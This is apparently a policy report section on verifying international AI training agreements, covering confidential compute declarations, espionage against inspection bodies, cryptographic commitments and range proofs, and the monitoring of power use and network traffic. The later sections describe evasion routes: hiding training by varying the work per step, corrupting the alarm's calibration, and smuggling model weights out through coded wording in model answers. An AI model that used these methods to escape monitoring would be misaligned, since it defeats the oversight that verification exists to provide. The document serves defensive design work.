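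National authorities also need a safe way to correct their declarations. Governments amend chemical declarations all the time, and most of the amendments are harmless. If an AI agreement treated every correction as an admission of wrongdoing, national authorities would have good reason to leave known errors in place. The agreement could instead allow corrections without penalty for, say, 90 days after each declaration, provided that the authority gave the reason and kept the old figure on file. The commission could then check whether any government's corrections always came just after an inspector had announced a visit.

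## What the records would reveal to competitors and rival states

A national authority that audits its companies properly will collect files that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to read. If it passes the files on, the commission will hold them too. The harm from a leak would depend heavily on the field, because some of the data are nearly public already, while others would let a thief copy a product.

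### What each field gives away

| Field | What a competitor could infer | What a rival government could infer | Available elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Spending and room for larger models | National capacity and whether export controls work | Often, as an estimate |
| Site location | Little beyond power and land costs | Where to spy, sabotage or strike | Usually for large sites |
| Run size and dates | When to expect a new model, and how large | The pace of a national programme | Sometimes, after release |
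| Utilisation | How good the developer's engineering is | How well the country uses the chips it has | Seldom |
| Training code | The developer's methods | The same, plus flaws to exploit | Seldom for leading closed models |
| Training data | Sources, and how the developer mixes them | Possible military or intelligence uses | In summary, for models on the EU market |
| Model weights | The finished product | A working copy whose safeguards it can remove | Only if the developer publishes them |

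Outsiders can already estimate many chip counts from sales records and the power and cooling that large sites need. An exact count would improve on these estimates, but probably not enough to change a competitor's plans.

Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to resist any rule that lets a rival locate all their chips, and note that even a hacker could use the chips' addresses. They think businesses would mind much less. A drafter could therefore ask for the addresses of commercial data centres and treat military ones separately, although the other side will probably worry most about those.

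The dates of a training run lose their commercial value fairly quickly. If a competitor learns in March that a very large run has just ended, it may bring forward its own release. By the following year the model is usually on sale and the date matters little. A commission could protect developers by accepting reports six months late, but then it could not stop a forbidden run in time.

A reader can also combine harmless fields to recover a sensitive one. Suppose the declaration lists the example run with 20,000 chips, 60 days and 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and leaves out utilisation to protect the developer. At full speed the chips would have performed 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, so anyone can divide the two figures and get a utilisation of 40%. A competitor that manages only 30% on the same chips then knows that better engineering could cut its time for the same run from 80 days to 60. Hiding utilisation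 requires omitting or blurring one of the other figures, or counting every chip as running at full speed, as suggested in the New START section.

The size of the training dataset can leak in a similar way. If a competitor believes the model has 400 billion active parameters, it can divide 4.1 × 10^25 operations by six times that number and conclude that the developer trained on about 17 trillion tokens. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) warns that even voluntary reports may let readers infer things the sender did not mean to disclose. Before finalizing the form, a drafter should ask an engineer to try to work out the figures it omits from those it includes.

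Raw logs reveal more than any of these figures. The record of crashes and restarts shows which problems the developer met, and the learning curve lets a competitor compare the developer's methods with its own. Code, data and weights are the most sensitive, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts them first among the things that verification has to protect from theft. Stolen weights would let a thief skip both the run, which would have cost about $58 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and much of the research that led up to it. A thief with only the code and data would still need the chips and the two months to do the run.

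### How a total can reveal one company's figure

The protection that defenders of certified totals claim for companies depends on how many companies are included and how much they differ in size. If a country has only two developers, each can subtract its own compute from the published total and learn the other's exactly.

With three developers, the less compute the smallest one used, the more closely the second largest can estimate the largest one's figure from the total. Suppose that developers A, B and C used 6 × 10^27, 4 × 10^27 and 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which add up to 1.26 × 10^28, the total of the invented country in the earlier section. B can subtract its own compute from the total and conclude that A used at most 8.6 × 10^27, which is 43% above the true figure and not very useful. If C had used only 0.4 × 10^27, the total would be 1.04 × 10^28, and B could conclude that A used at most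 6.4 × 10^27, which is within 7% of the true figure.

Statistical offices face this problem whenever they publish the sales or output of an industry with a few large firms. Many require a minimum number of contributors, often three. Some also refuse to publish a total if one firm accounts for more than a set share, such as 60%. Under a more exact test, the p-percent rule, the office subtracts the two largest contributions from the total and withholds the total if the remainder is less than p percent of the largest contribution. The rule focuses on the two largest firms because the second largest can subtract more from the total than any other competitor, and so can estimate the largest firm's contribution most closely. A total that protects the largest firm from the second largest also protects all the other firms.

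With p set at 10, the remainder in the example must be at least 0.6, so the government could publish the total when C used 2.6 but not when C used 0.4. The 60% rule would allow publication in both cases, because A's share is 48% in the first and 58% in the second. The p-percent rule is the better choice here because it directly measures how closely B can estimate A's use.

Outside knowledge makes the estimate more precise. If B has studied satellite images and chip sales and knows C's 2.6 to within 20%, or about 0.5, it can work out A's figure to within about 0.5, which is 9% of 6. The total passes the simple rule even though B can estimate A's figure this closely. Some offices use a version of the rule that allows for prior knowledge, and a rule for AI should do the same, because outsiders can observe large data centres. If B and C share their figures, they can calculate A's exactly, and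 no version of the rule that assumes a single firm is making the estimate prevents that.

Breaking a total into parts creates further risks. Suppose A used 3 × 10^27 FLOP in the north of the country, where it is the only developer, and the same amount in the south, where B and C have all their chips. If the government withholds the northern figure but publishes 9.6 × 10^27 for the south and 12.6 × 10^27 for the country, any reader can subtract to find how much A used in the north. The government therefore has to withhold the southern figure too, even though it is safe by itself, and publish only the national total.

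Changes from year to year can have the same effect. If the only new data centre in a given year has 20,000 chips, the increase in the national total is roughly the computation those chips did, and dividing it by the most they could have done that year gives their utilisation. Rounding the totals makes this estimate less precise. If the site adds about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the two annual totals are around 10^28, rounding each total to three significant figures leaves the increase uncertain by up to 10^26 in either direction. Utilisation could then be anywhere between about 24% and 56%, a range most competitors could have guessed.

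Such rules would probably prevent many countries from publishing a total for AI training, since few have three large developers of similar size. A government could still report a total to a commission in confidence. But the commission would need to be careful about sharing the figure with every party, because the parties' companies may be among the contributors. For example, a Chinese developer that rents chips in Southeast Asia could subtract its own use from the host country's total to find the combined use of the other contributors.

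### Why a commission would attract spies

If the commission has copies of everything, a spy who wants the records of 20 developers may need to break into only one organisation instead of 20. Extra copies also make any single record more likely to be stolen. Suppose that each organisation holding a record has a 10% chance of losing it to spies in a given year, independently of the others. A copy at the commission raises the chance that the record is stolen from 10% to 19%, and a third copy at the national authority raises it to 27%. These figures are invented, and good security at the commission would reduce the added risk, but it wouldn't remove it.

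The best-known case of spying through an arms-control body comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for checking that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan believed he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi regime. The US government confirmed that it had intercepted Iraqi radio traffic, but said it did so with UNSCOM to find hidden weapons.

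A second article that March was more damaging. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and for years its inspectors collected the tapes. In 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. According to Gellman (1999), the American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages had little to do with forbidden weapons. UNSCOM's chairman did not know about the interception, and US officials had considered the risk of discrediting the inspections and accepted it.

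Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM when the relays went up, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. The White House did not clearly deny it. Its spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. On this evidence, the main claim is probable but not proven.

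For an AI agreement, how the spying was done matters as much as the fact that it happened. The operatives came in with the monitoring equipment, so they did not need to steal a declaration, and a rule limiting who may read company records would not have stopped them. If inspectors install power meters or network sensors in a data centre, both sides will have to examine the devices and decide who repairs them.

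Inspectors can also report home without planting anything. A US official told journalists that Americans on UNSCOM's teams had worked only for UNSCOM, but added that the US government debriefed them afterwards. A government could likewise debrief an engineer who had read training code. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel that reviewed the inspections later recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. That would ease concerns about loyalty, but few AI engineers currently work for international bodies, so a new commission might have to borrow its first inspectors.

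Spies can also attack such a body from outside. In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers travelled to The Hague on diplomatic passports to break into the OPCW's computer networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. They put Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot of a hire car and parked it next to the headquarters. They planned to go next to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that was analysing the substance British authorities linked to the poisoning of a former Russian officer. Dutch military intelligence interrupted them on 13 April, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*.

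No court has tested the US charges. Russia's deputy foreign minister called them groundless, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt*. The charges also don't show that the group obtained any chemical declarations, since the Dutch stopped it during the attempt. The Netherlands, as host country, is responsible for protecting the OPCW's headquarters (OPCW 2018). An AI commission would likewise depend on its host's counter-intelligence, so its location would matter.

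The same indictment describes a successful theft. According to US prosecutors, the group broke into several anti-doping organisations after investigators had exposed Russia's doping programme. It got into the World Anti-Doping Agency's database with the password of one Olympic official, whom it had followed to Rio de Janeiro. Members then changed some of the documents, published private or medical information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, and contacted about 186 reporters to spread the story.

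The stolen password gave access only to what that official could see, and the rest of the database stayed safe. A commission can limit what a thief could take in the same way, by giving each employee access to only a few files. The thieves also altered what they published. Someone who stole a developer's log could change one figure and release it as proof of a forbidden run. The commission would need a reliable way to show what the original contained, or the company might spend months answering a forgery.

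### The tradeoff between transparency and security

These cases are examples of a general problem that the political scientists Coe and Vaynman use to explain why arms races are so common. Two rivals could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they seldom do. A state could in principle admit enough inspectors to satisfy its rival that it isn't secretly cheating, so fear of cheating cannot be the whole reason. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who learn whether a state is cheating also learn other things, some of which would help their own government in a war or an arms race.

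In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. Leaving aside the fact that future gains count for less than present ones, the first state will keep to a deal if

chance that cheating ends the deal × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating

Cheating ends the deal if the new weapons work, because they soon become obvious, or if the monitoring state detects the attempt first. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 10 units to a state and that cheating would bring it a net 3 on average. To deter cheating, the chance that it ends the deal must then be at least 30%. If 10% of attempts to arm succeed, monitoring must detect about 22% of the rest to reach 30%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of detection the transparency requirement.

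The security requirement, by contrast, sets an upper limit on monitoring. More intrusive monitoring reveals more of a state's weak points to the other government, until that government would rather attack or arm than keep its promise. If this happens at a detection rate of 60%, the two states can choose any rate between 22% and 60%. If it happens at 15%, no rate meets both requirements, and the states will not make a deal even though each would gain from one.

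The model also implies that if monitoring reveals nothing else of military value, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. How good it must be depends on how much a state could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. This counts against critics who would reject any declaration that might miss a violation.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the offices of a security service that both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq had stopped the programmes by 1996, but it had good reason to think the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him. In the early 1930s, British ministers resisted inspections because they would have exposed how few military supplies Britain had, and France might then have stopped believing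 in British guarantees. During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty but later decided it could not accept them on its own territory.

The British case is relevant to AI because the secret was a weakness. A government that presents itself as an AI power may not want others to learn that its chips sit idle half the time. Such a government would prefer a certified total with very little supporting detail, even if it had no illegal run to hide.

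The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the evidence is limited because Coe and Vaynman chose them and because other obstacles, such as domestic opposition, were also present. Their theory also covers only secrets that affect the balance of power. A developer's training code may be worth billions to the company but matter little in a war, so a government could decide to give it up for the sake of a treaty, even though the company would probably disagree.

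### How the tradeoff applies to AI

Harack and colleagues, at Oxford and elsewhere, apply the theory to AI. They say how bad the tradeoff is depends on how sensitive the information is, how precisely the method answers the question, and what the other side can already find out for itself. Precision matters because a check that proved compliance and revealed nothing more would not reduce security.

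Checking AI compliance is likely to require close inspection, because training runs look much like other heavy computing. Coe and Vaynman expect a severe tradeoff between verification and secrecy when the forbidden activity is small, quick to carry out or similar to civilian work, because inspectors then have to look more closely. Harack and colleagues cite biological weapons as a warning. Inspectors could hardly tell defensive research from offensive without studying the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets, and this is one of the main reasons the treaty banning such weapons has no formal verification system.

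Most large training runs take place in commercial buildings. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are safer at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in defence or policing, because fewer state secrets are nearby. The tradeoff between transparency and security should therefore be fairly mild for a data centre that trains and runs consumer products, and severe for one that also serves an intelligence agency. Governments could ease it by keeping the two kinds of work in separate buildings. They would need to do this before an agreement starts, because moving military work out of a shared data centre afterwards would look suspicious.

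Harack and colleagues expect workable compromises for most of the agreements they study. They focus on state secrets and say less about company secrets because they reason that a method good enough for armies and intelligence agencies will usually protect a business too. That is plausible for break-ins by foreign spies, but less convincing for domestic competitors, who may have friends in the national authority. A system designed to keep out foreigners would not necessarily stop such competitors.

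### What rivals know already

If a rival's intelligence service already knows everything a declaration would accidentally reveal, the declaration does not harm security. Harack and colleagues present this as hypothetical, but parts of it have happened. In the 1920s the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because nobody could build a battleship in secret. The British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one from somebody.

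For AI, this reply is strongest for the number of chips at large sites and weakens further down the table of fields, because satellites do not show utilisation or code. A foreign service may have stolen these from a company anyway, and keeping records from a commission does not prevent such theft. The US indictment alleges that one of the Russian officers studied the networks of Westinghouse, an American nuclear company, from 2014, and that the group sent Westinghouse employees fraudulent emails to obtain their passwords.

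How far this holds for AI developers depends on how well each guards its systems. Outsiders can't easily judge that security, since a company gains little by announcing a theft and may not have noticed it. A government may know from its own spies that a rival has a certain file, but it can hardly tell the negotiators without giving away its source. Commercial competitors, by contrast, have no satellites or agents, so a figure that every major intelligence service knows may still be new to them. It would be reasonable to give such a figure to the commission but not publish it.

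### Confidentiality rules and managed access

Chemical and nuclear inspectors have worked inside private companies for decades under rules meant to protect trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs, and a separate commission settles disputes over leaks. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable if its staff breach confidentiality, so a company whose valuable formula leaked this way could not expect the organisation to compensate it.

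The Convention also provides for managed access, which means letting inspectors in while hiding what they do not need to see. During a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one state requests at another's site, the hosts may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, and ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever they hid is unrelated to the suspected violation.

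In nuclear inspections, a state can ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The agency then has no copy that a spy could steal from its files, but the documents must stay available for its inspectors to see again. A training log could stay with the developer or the national authority on the same terms, as long as someone made sure that nobody edited it between visits.

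A device can sometimes replace the visitor. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators designed a sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a forbidden type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides knew that the new procedures would miss some violations. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty became possible because inspections were narrower and Soviet leaders changed their minds about the risks.

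The record of these arrangements is encouraging but inconclusive. Companies accept some 200 OPCW industry inspections a year, which they and their governments would presumably resist if secrets regularly leaked. However, a company may never learn that an inspector talked, so the absence of scandals is only weak evidence that nothing was lost. AI records are also more vulnerable to leaks than most of what chemical inspectors see. An inspector who walks past a reactor vessel leaves with only an impression of it, whereas a copied file of model weights works as well as the original.

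The EU's rules on confidential AI records could supplement these precedents, but they are too new to have much of a record.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding data also makes a state less secure, because others may assume the worst. In 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded, with almost no direct evidence, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. They knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so they were not surprised to find nothing, and many officials took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. Iraq's secrecy protected its leader's security arrangements, but the invasion that followed destroyed the regime. The war had other motives, but the missing information made the case for it much easier to believe.

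The same reasoning applies to a bare total for AI. A cautious rival that sees only the invented country's total has to allow for the six large runs that a 5% error could conceal, and it may respond by training larger models or tightening its chip exports. The country's developers would have kept their records private, but they would then face a faster competitor or have fewer chips. The rival would have less to fear if they handed over a list of runs with dates and sizes, most of which competitors could have estimated within a year anyway.

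Spying through a verification body can also harm the state that does it. By March 1999 Iraq was blocking all international inspections and Russia was calling for UNSCOM's abolition, and the reports of espionage strengthened Russia's argument. The United States had obtained some military messages but had helped discredit inspections it wanted to continue. A government that expects to rely on AI declarations for many years has a similar reason not to spy through the commission, though that reason did not stop the United States in Iraq.

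## Checking company records without handing them over

Many governments would probably let a commission check a few company records but refuse to give it copies of all of them. Cryptographic commitments, developed by cryptographers in the 1980s, partly solve this problem. A commitment is a short code that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. The state hands over the code immediately and can hand over the record later or not at all. Anyone who has both can check that they match.

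The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same code, but changing one digit in the file produces a completely different code. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to find two files with the same code.

### A sealed declaration for North Korea

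Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, applied the idea to a deadlock between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites early in any disarmament process. North Korea had reason to refuse, because the list could be used to target the sites if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would write the whole declaration at the outset but give the United States only a code for it, short enough to fit on a piece of paper. North Korea would then reveal the entries one site at a time as the talks progressed, and inspectors would visit each site to check its entry.

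The scheme makes lying risky because North Korea would have to commit to every entry before it knew what American intelligence might find later. Under an AI agreement, a state could likewise seal the record of a training run immediately and open it a year later, when competitors would gain little from it. Opening it then would be too late to stop a forbidden run, but the state could not rewrite the record once suspicions arose.

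### Sealing the records of 50 sites

The invented country from the earlier section has 50 data centres and a certified total of 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP. Its national authority would first write one record per site, with the address, the number of chips and the runs that took place there. It would add a long random number to each record and hash the two together, which gives 50 codes. It would then join the codes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat this with the results until only one code remained. Computer scientists call this a hash tree, or Merkle tree.

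Every round of pairing comes out even only if the number of records is a power of two, so the authority would add 14 blank records to make 64. The blank records would also hide the exact number of sites. After six rounds, the authority would have a single top code, which it would give to the commission along with the certified total.

Suppose the commission picks site 17. The authority hands over that site's record, its random number and six codes from the tree, one from each level. The commission hashes the record with its random number, joins the result to the first code and hashes again, then repeats this step with each of the other five codes. If the final result matches the top code it received at the start, this is the record that the authority sealed. The six codes take up 192 bytes and reveal nothing about the other 49 sites.

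The commission must choose after it has the top code, and in a way the state cannot predict. If neither side trusts the other to choose fairly, each can seal a number, then both open them and add the numbers together. If the state's number is 31 and the commission's is 36, the sum is 67, and the remainder after dividing by 50 is 17. Neither side can steer the result because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests public random number generators for a state that has no treaty partner but wants to show by satellite that some of its missile silos are empty.

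Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to choose the order in which its sites are opened, starting with those the Americans already know. That may be a necessary concession in a disarmament process that will eventually open every site. It would be a bad rule for a commission that opens only ten sites out of 50, because the state would choose ten it had declared truthfully. The earlier figures on the chance of catching a false entry apply only if the sites are chosen at random.

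A record can also have layers. In the North Korean design, the outer layer gives the site's type, coordinates and status, along with a code that seals an inner layer with the number of warheads and missiles. An AI record could have the address and chip count in the outer layer, the list of runs in the next, and the codes for the training logs in the layer below that. The commission could then open the chip count at ten sites but the logs at only one.

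### Why each record needs a random number

Without the random number, a rival could work out what a sealed record contains by guessing. If it knew the site's address from satellite images and the format of the form, it could try every chip count from 10,000 to 30,000 in steps of 100, every utilisation from 20% to 60% in whole percentages, every start date in the year and every length from 1 to 100 days. At a billion guesses a second, a computer would hash all of these roughly 300 million combinations in less than a second, and one of the results would match.

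A random 256-bit number makes such guessing hopeless, because the rival would have to try about 10^77 numbers for each guess. Each record needs its own number. If the authority used the same one everywhere, opening the record for site 17 would reveal that number along with the code of the neighbouring record in the tree, and the rival could start guessing that record's contents. To avoid storing thousands of numbers, the authority can calculate them from one secret key, as Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose for the United States and Russia in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*.

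Philippe and colleagues add another random number, which the inspectors supply, to prove that the state produced the code after receiving that number. If the commission sent a data centre a new number every morning and received a code for that day's training log every evening, the operator could not write or edit the log weeks later.

Rival states may also distrust each other's hash functions. Perry and Zhukov's system runs an American function and a Russian one on the same data and puts the two codes side by side, so a forger would have to defeat both. A weakness in either function could still help someone guess the content, so this protects against forgery better than against spying. Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers produced two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older standard, as experts had predicted years earlier. An agreement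 meant to last for decades should therefore let the parties reseal old records with a newer function.

### Proving that hidden entries add up to the total

So far, nothing connects the top code to the certified total. The 50 sealed records might add up to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, and the commission would not know unless it opened them all.

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem when they want to prove how much they owe their customers without publishing anyone's balance. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) reviews the solutions. In the oldest one, each node in the hash tree contains the sum of the figures below it, so the top node contains the total. But anyone who checks one entry also sees some of the sums beside it. If the invented country used this method, checking site 17's entry could reveal the exact compute of its neighbour in the tree.

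Later designs hide the figures with Pedersen commitments, which can be added together while they are still sealed. The code for a site is

code = v × G + r × H

where v is the site's FLOP, r is a random number, and G and H are two fixed public values in a number system where multiplying is easy but working backwards is infeasible. Adding the codes of two sites gives

(v₁ + v₂) × G + (r₁ + r₂) × H

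which is a valid code for the sum of their FLOP. The commission can therefore add up all 50 codes itself. The authority then reveals only the total FLOP and the sum of the 50 random numbers. If these produce the same code, the hidden entries add up to the declared total.

The authority could still hide computation by using a negative number. Suppose the sites actually performed 1.36 × 10^28 FLOP, because one of them hosted a secret run of 10^27. The authority could seal all 50 true figures, put −10^27 in one of the blank records and still arrive at 1.26 × 10^28. To prevent this, it has to attach a range proof to each code, showing that the hidden number lies between zero and some upper bound. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) cites a size of 688 bytes and a checking time of 3.9 milliseconds for one common type of range proof. The proofs for all 64 records would total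 about 44 kilobytes and take about a quarter of a second to check.

Besides protecting the total, range proofs can show that individual runs stayed within a limit. If an agreement limits single runs to 10^26 FLOP, the commission can subtract a run's sealed size from the limit to get a sealed code for the difference. The authority then proves that the difference is not negative. If it did this for every run on a hidden list, the commission would know that no listed run exceeded the limit without learning any run's size. A government that wants to keep its companies' figures private could make its certified total much more useful by offering these proofs with it.

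More complicated rules need a more general kind of proof, which shows that hidden data satisfy a set of conditions. Perry and Zhukov's system seals an entry whenever a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, and attaches a proof that the change obeys the treaty. For example, a rail journey must take a plausible amount of time. If a blizzard delays the train, the warhead's owner cannot produce the normal proof, and instead flags an exception and explains it. The team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

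Perry and Zhukov also show how opening one field can reveal others. If a state reveals that an entry records maintenance, and the rules forbid moving a warhead during maintenance, the other side also learns where the warhead was in the previous entry. An AI form would need to be checked for such inferences, just as an ordinary declaration would. No proof can hide what the total itself reveals in a country with few developers.

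### What a commitment cannot show

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since the state sealed it, but not that the record was true or that the list was complete. If the authority writes 15,000 chips for a site that has 20,000, the tree will preserve the false number, and a valid proof can show that 50 false figures add up to a false total.

Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that verification depends on accurate data, but they expect the American and Russian warhead databases to be accurate because each country needs to know where its warheads are. Companies similarly need good records of their chips for billing and planning. That is a reason to seal the records they actually use before anyone prepares a separate version for the commission.

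Philippe and colleagues propose a partial remedy for missing sites. They lay a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over a map of North Korea and give each point its own entry in the tree. Most entries contain a sealed statement that there is nothing to declare. If American intelligence suspects a building, the United States can name its coordinates, and North Korea has to unseal the entry for that point. The entry shows either that North Korea had already declared the site or that it had denied the site in writing, in which case it must accept a special inspection.

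A grid would also work for data centres, though a larger country would need millions of points or a more compact structure. With the simple tree of 50 records, a state could prove that a site was on the list, but could prove that it was missing only by opening every record. The grid would not help the commission find hidden sites, and to use it the commission must tell the state which building it suspects.

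Companies could also check the list themselves. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange can ask for proof that it counted their balance, and a developer could ask its national authority for proof that it counted the developer's records. Mohamed and Karame describe how this kind of check can fail. An exchange that cannot cover its debts records a customer's balance as zero, and the customer agrees not to check in return for priority on withdrawals. If the deal goes wrong, the customer can still complain and claim to be an innocent victim.

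The proposed remedy is to require the customer's signature for every change to an entry. For AI, this would stop a national authority from altering an honest company's record, and would leave evidence against a manager who signed a false one. It would not help if the government and the company both wanted a false entry.

### Repeating part of a training run

To check whether a record is true, the commission has to compare it with other evidence. The main technical methods differ widely in what they reveal and require.

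| Method | What the commission learns | Equipment | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating part of a run | Whether the result matches; also code and data, unless a secure machine does the work | Saved copies of the model and a cluster to run them on | Research systems, mainly for fine-tuning |
| Measuring power | How a chip's or site's power use varies | A probe or meter, and recordings of permitted work | A trial on one chip; simulations of whole sites |
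| Recording network traffic | Codes for the traffic, and the result of later checks | Taps, filtering devices, storage and a secure cluster | A detailed design without a hardware test |
| Jointly inspected data centre | Only the answers that both sides allow out | A small guarded cluster of chips that both sides accept | An unsolved engineering problem |

A training run consists of many small steps, in which the chips process some data and adjust the model's weights. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which they can restart after a crash. If the developer sends the commission a code for each checkpoint when saving it, the commission can later pick two consecutive checkpoints. Someone then loads the earlier one, repeats the steps in between with the same software and data, and compares the result with the later one.

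The example run used 20,000 chips for 60 days. Hourly checkpoints would divide it into 1,440 segments. Repeating 14 of them, about 1%, would take 280,000 chip-hours, or nearly 12 days on a cluster of 1,000 similar chips. The developer would also have to store the checkpoints. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the weights alone would take up more than a petabyte across all the checkpoints, so an agreement might allow fewer checkpoints and longer segments.

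A successful repetition is good evidence for the FLOP figure because it confirms the model's design and the amount of data it processed in those segments. Without these details, outsiders could be wrong by a factor of two, as discussed earlier. But a successful repetition does not show that the site's other chips were idle or that the developer declared all its runs.

Honest repetitions of a computation do not always match exactly, because chips round their results and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, therefore accepts a range of results from honest runs on different hardware. The range must be narrow enough to catch cheating but wide enough for honest developers to pass. The alternative is to repeat the work on the same hardware with the same settings. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O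 Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, finished models can already give results that are identical to the last bit under fixed conditions, and DeepSeek has published software that does this in a large commercial model with little apparent loss of speed.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces how much work must be repeated. Its system divides the model into blocks of layers and seals the data that pass between them. A customer can later choose one block and a few steps, and a protected area of a chip repeats only those. This is encouraging for a commission with a small cluster, but the system is meant for customers who suspect a supplier of doing less than it promised. A government that wanted to hide a run could spend far more on deception than such a supplier.

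In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed how to detect code and data designed to fool checks that repeat only part of the declared work as an open research problem. This may be why only three of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include repeating declared work, while seven include on-site inspectors.

### Measuring power

Power measurements reveal much less about a company's methods than its code does, and they are hard to falsify if the commission controls the meter. Researchers have mostly trained software to recognise the electrical pattern of AI training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the patterns of work the operator was allowed to do, so that anything else would raise an alarm.

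The trial used a current probe clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The chip was permitted to run a small finished model or sit idle. Kimpson then trained a model on it openly, and also tried to hide training in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work or running both at once. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

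The weak point is that the operator controls the chip while the commission records permitted work. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the alarm usually goes off constantly, so everyone notices. If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the software can end up treating training as normal. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level stopped the software from detecting one form of hidden training. Testing the alarm with ordinary training did not expose the problem, because the software still flagged ordinary training.

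Inspectors would have to watch the recording closely, repeat it on several days, and test the alarm with work that closely resembles the permitted kind. In the trial, an alarm based on one day's recording flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a weather simulation. The trial used a tiny model on one chip, and a commercial operator would have many more activities to record.

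A commission would probably measure the power used by whole buildings, since putting a probe on each of a million chips would be impractical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes how to detect training from a pattern in a building's power use. Chips that train together alternate about once a second between heavy computation and a lower-power phase in which they exchange results. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of openly conducted training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples that contained no training.

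Only one of eight ways to hide the rhythm succeeded, which was to vary the work per step by large amounts. The strongest variations hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used them over a full day. Small training experiments suggest that an operator using them would also need roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

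This would be most useful at a site that claims only to run finished models for customers, a claim described earlier as a convenient false explanation for missing chip-hours. It would help less at a site that openly trains models, since the rhythm does not show whether a run used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Other machines with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. The paper relies on a model of a data centre's power use, not measurements from a real one, so a sensible next step would be a trial at a working data centre.

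Repeating a run and measuring power complement each other. Kimpson reports that a verifier who can re-run the declared work can estimate much tighter limits on hidden compute from power use.

### Recording network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting devices on every cable between a data centre's machines and the outside world. The devices hash everything that passes. The commission receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data. When the commission picks a hash, the operator sends the data behind it to a secure cluster, which checks that the data came from declared work. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's devices send, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

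The devices also have to stop an operator from smuggling a model out inside ordinary traffic, so that the result of a secret run stays in the building and is useless. They rewrite the unused parts of each data packet and send packets on a fixed schedule, so nobody can hide a message in the unused data or the timing. The answers that models give customers are harder to control, since small choices of words can carry a code. The paper estimates that an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a site with 200,000 busy chips in under three days. Software that makes the answers exactly repeatable could reduce this leak.

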